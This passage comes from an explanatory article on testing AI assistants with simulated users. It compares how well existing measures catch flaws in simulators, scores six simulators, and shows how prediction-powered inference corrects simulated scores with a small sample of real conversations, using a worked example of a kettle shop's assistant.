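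Of three existing sets of measures, those from SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six defects, and the set from VISTA, a toolkit for simulating users, detected five. A defect counted as detected if at least one measure in the set reliably fell. No set detected favouritism, although favouritism changed the agents' scores and ranks.

Some measures gave higher scores to flawed simulated users. On VISTA's best measure, users told to approve broken work scored higher than the normal users in about 99% of comparisons between groups. This may be because a user who accepts everything rarely says anything that contradicts their profile.

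The researchers' replacement has three levels. The first checks whether simulated users rank agents in the same order as real users do. The second, the group level, compares the overall behaviour of simulated and real users, such as how often they report a bug and how their feedback changes after an error. The third, the individual level, checks whether each simulated user keeps the original person's goal, constraints and manner. Together, these measures detected all ten defects.

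That result is less decisive than it sounds because the researchers chose the defects and designed the measures, and a larger set of measures has more chances to catch a defect. It is also much easier to detect a defect on average across conversations than in a single one. For the five defects in the portrayal of a particular user, a cut-off strict enough to let through only 5% of defective conversations also rejected about 90% of normal ones.

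Two errors can also cancel out. The normal simulated users wrote more messages than real people, so making them stop too early raised the group-level realism score.

The researchers then scored their six simulators from 0 to 100 on each level:

| Simulator | Ranking of agents | Group behaviour | Individual users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile-based, with Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| SimulatorArena's method, with GPT-5-mini | 57 | 79 | 74 |
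| Profile-based, with GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| Profile-based, with GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| Method from tau-bench's successor, with GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS | 27 | 82 | 61 |

No simulator scored best on all three levels. The two that were worst at ranking agents tied for second on group behaviour, so an evaluator who chose a simulator by how closely its simulated users resembled real users as a group could end up with one that ranks agents poorly. The simulators also run on different language models, so the table doesn't show whether a simulator's results come from its method or its model.

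At the ranking level, the same AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labels users' reactions for both the simulated and the reference ranking, so its errors can make the simulator look more accurate than it is. If the judge mistakes a weary "ok, next" for approval, and one agent's style draws many such replies, that agent will rank too high in both.

The satisfaction formula adds to this problem because a real user who gives up and leaves counts in the agent's favour. The formula takes the number of times users accept the agent's work or stop, subtracts the number of times they correct or reject it, and divides the result by the number of labelled reactions. A better reference would use ratings from the real users, or at least labels from people who read a sample of the sessions.

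### Correcting a simulated score with a small human sample

An evaluator who can run only a few conversations with people can still use them to correct the results of a large simulated test. An accurate simulator isn't enough by itself. Hullman and colleagues describe an analysis in which an AI's labels were 90% accurate, but 95% confidence intervals based on them contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This can happen when errors are more common in some groups than in others, which biases comparisons between them.

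Prediction-powered inference treats each simulated result as a prediction of the human one and uses a sample with both results to measure how wrong the predictions are. Suppose the shop runs one of its assistants with simulated customers on 2,000 cases, and it succeeds in 75% of them. The shop then picks another 100 cases at random from the same pool and runs each with both a simulated customer and a person. The assistant succeeds in 74% with simulation and 62% with people. The corrected estimate is

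75 + (62 − 74) = 63%.

The same sum can be written as 62 + (75 − 74). The human result goes up by one point because, with simulated customers, the 100 cases were slightly harder than the other 2,000. The simulator's 12-point bias cancels out, so the simulator can be too easy or too hard overall, as long as the same cases are hard with simulated customers as with real people.

The precision of the estimate shows this. Its standard error is

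√(variance of the paired differences / 100 + variance of the simulated results / 2,000).

With the 100 human conversations alone, the standard error would be 4.9 points. The table shows what happens when the shop adds the simulations:

| Correlation of the paired results | Cases out of 100 with the same result | Standard error, full correction | Standard error, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 | 6.3 | 4.8 |
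| 0.5 | 77 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| 0.7 | 86 | 3.7 | 3.5 |

With a correlation of 0.1, the full correction gives a worse estimate than ignoring the simulator would, because it mostly adds the simulator's noise. In this example, the full correction helps only if the correlation exceeds about 0.47.

*PPI++* (2023) therefore introduced a weight, λ, for the simulated results:

estimate = 62 + λ · (75 − 74).

The shop can set the weight λ anywhere from 0, which ignores the simulator, to 1, which uses the full correction. The best weight is about 0.1 for the weakest simulator in the table and 0.7 for the strongest. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) says that adding predictions in this way never makes an estimate less precise, but this guarantee applies to large samples. *No Free Lunch* (2025) points out that the evaluator has to estimate the weight from the same few cases used for the human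 average. With 100 cases, and especially with 20, the estimated weight may be wrong enough to lose the benefit.

The method also depends on how the shop obtains the 100 pairs. If it picks easy cases, or adjusts the simulator to match these 100 people, the correction will be too small for other cases. The estimate also applies only to the kind of people in the sample. If they are role-players, 63% is the expected success rate with role-players, no matter how many simulated conversations the shop runs.

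The shop also cannot reuse one model's correction for another. In the first table, the simulator overstated A by 30 points and B by 5, so applying A's correction to B would give B a score of 40% instead of 65%. Each new assistant needs its own paired conversations, unless earlier tests with many assistants have shown that the interaction is small.

### What the correction has saved so far

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) used the method to test AI systems that control robots. They recreated real scenes in a physics simulator and ran a random subset of them on the real robot as well. With the correction, they needed 20% to 25% fewer real trials for similar precision. In one example, the simulation differed so much from reality that it brought no benefit.

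The gains have been smaller for simulated people. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted by a language model. The combined estimate was at best as precise as one from 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. In another application, to two large social surveys with 100 human responses, the gain was up to 14%. By the formula for the best weight, a gain of 13% corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.35 between real and predicted answers. Better simulators should help, but people don't always give the same answer twice, which limits how accurately any simulator can predict them.

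Other recent work tries to use the human sample more efficiently. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) applies the method to surveys with simulated respondents, where precision again depends on how much people and the model still differ after weighting. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) uses earlier surveys to predict which questions will have the largest remaining differences, so researchers can collect more human answers to those questions. If simulated customers had already proved reliable for simple returns, the kettle shop could use most of its human conversations to test lost receipts and partial refunds. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) applies the same idea to automatic measures of text quality, which an evaluator could judge by how much human work they save.

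These applications involve robots, surveys and texts. In a conversation, a simulated user's early message can change the rest of the exchange, so the paired results may match less often than they do for a single survey answer. The shop can use a first batch of pairs to roughly estimate the correlation before it pays for more.

Sometimes the correction isn't worth the trouble. Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers with enough human data to estimate the bias would be just as happy using those data alone. With 100 people per model, B's 15-point lead over A has a standard error of about 7 points, so the shop could choose B from these data alone, but couldn't say precisely how much better it is.

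### What a report should disclose about its test partners

A reader can judge whether a result transfers only if the report describes the partners as carefully as the system under test. For the shop's test, a useful report would include the following:

| Subject | What the shop should disclose |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | The claim it set out to test, the customers it concerns, and when it fixed both |
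| Simulated customers | The exact model versions, instructions and settings, what they knew about each case, and when they could end the chat |
| People | How many took part, how the shop recruited and paid them, and whether they had a kettle of their own to return |
| Amount of evidence | The numbers of cases, partners and conversations for each combination of assistant and partner |
| Results | The score for every combination, with its uncertainty |
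| Scoring | Who or what judged success, whether the same judge produced the reference, and how the shop checked it |
| Selection | How many simulators and prompts it tried, which conversations it left out, and which cases and people it kept unseen |
| Correction | The paired results, the weight, and the estimate from people alone |

The full table of results matters most, because readers can use it to calculate a rank correlation or an interaction but can't recover the table from an average. For absolute scores, the calibration error is also worth including, along with the same error measured between two groups of people.

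Evaluators should also keep the conversations themselves, because the model behind a simulated customer may change or disappear within a few months, and instructions for rerunning the test would then not be enough. Junjie Chen therefore published the record of every conversation and a program that recalculates all the results without calling a model. Another evaluator can use such records to correct a scoring error years later, as long as participants have agreed to the release and the shop has removed names, addresses and order numbers.
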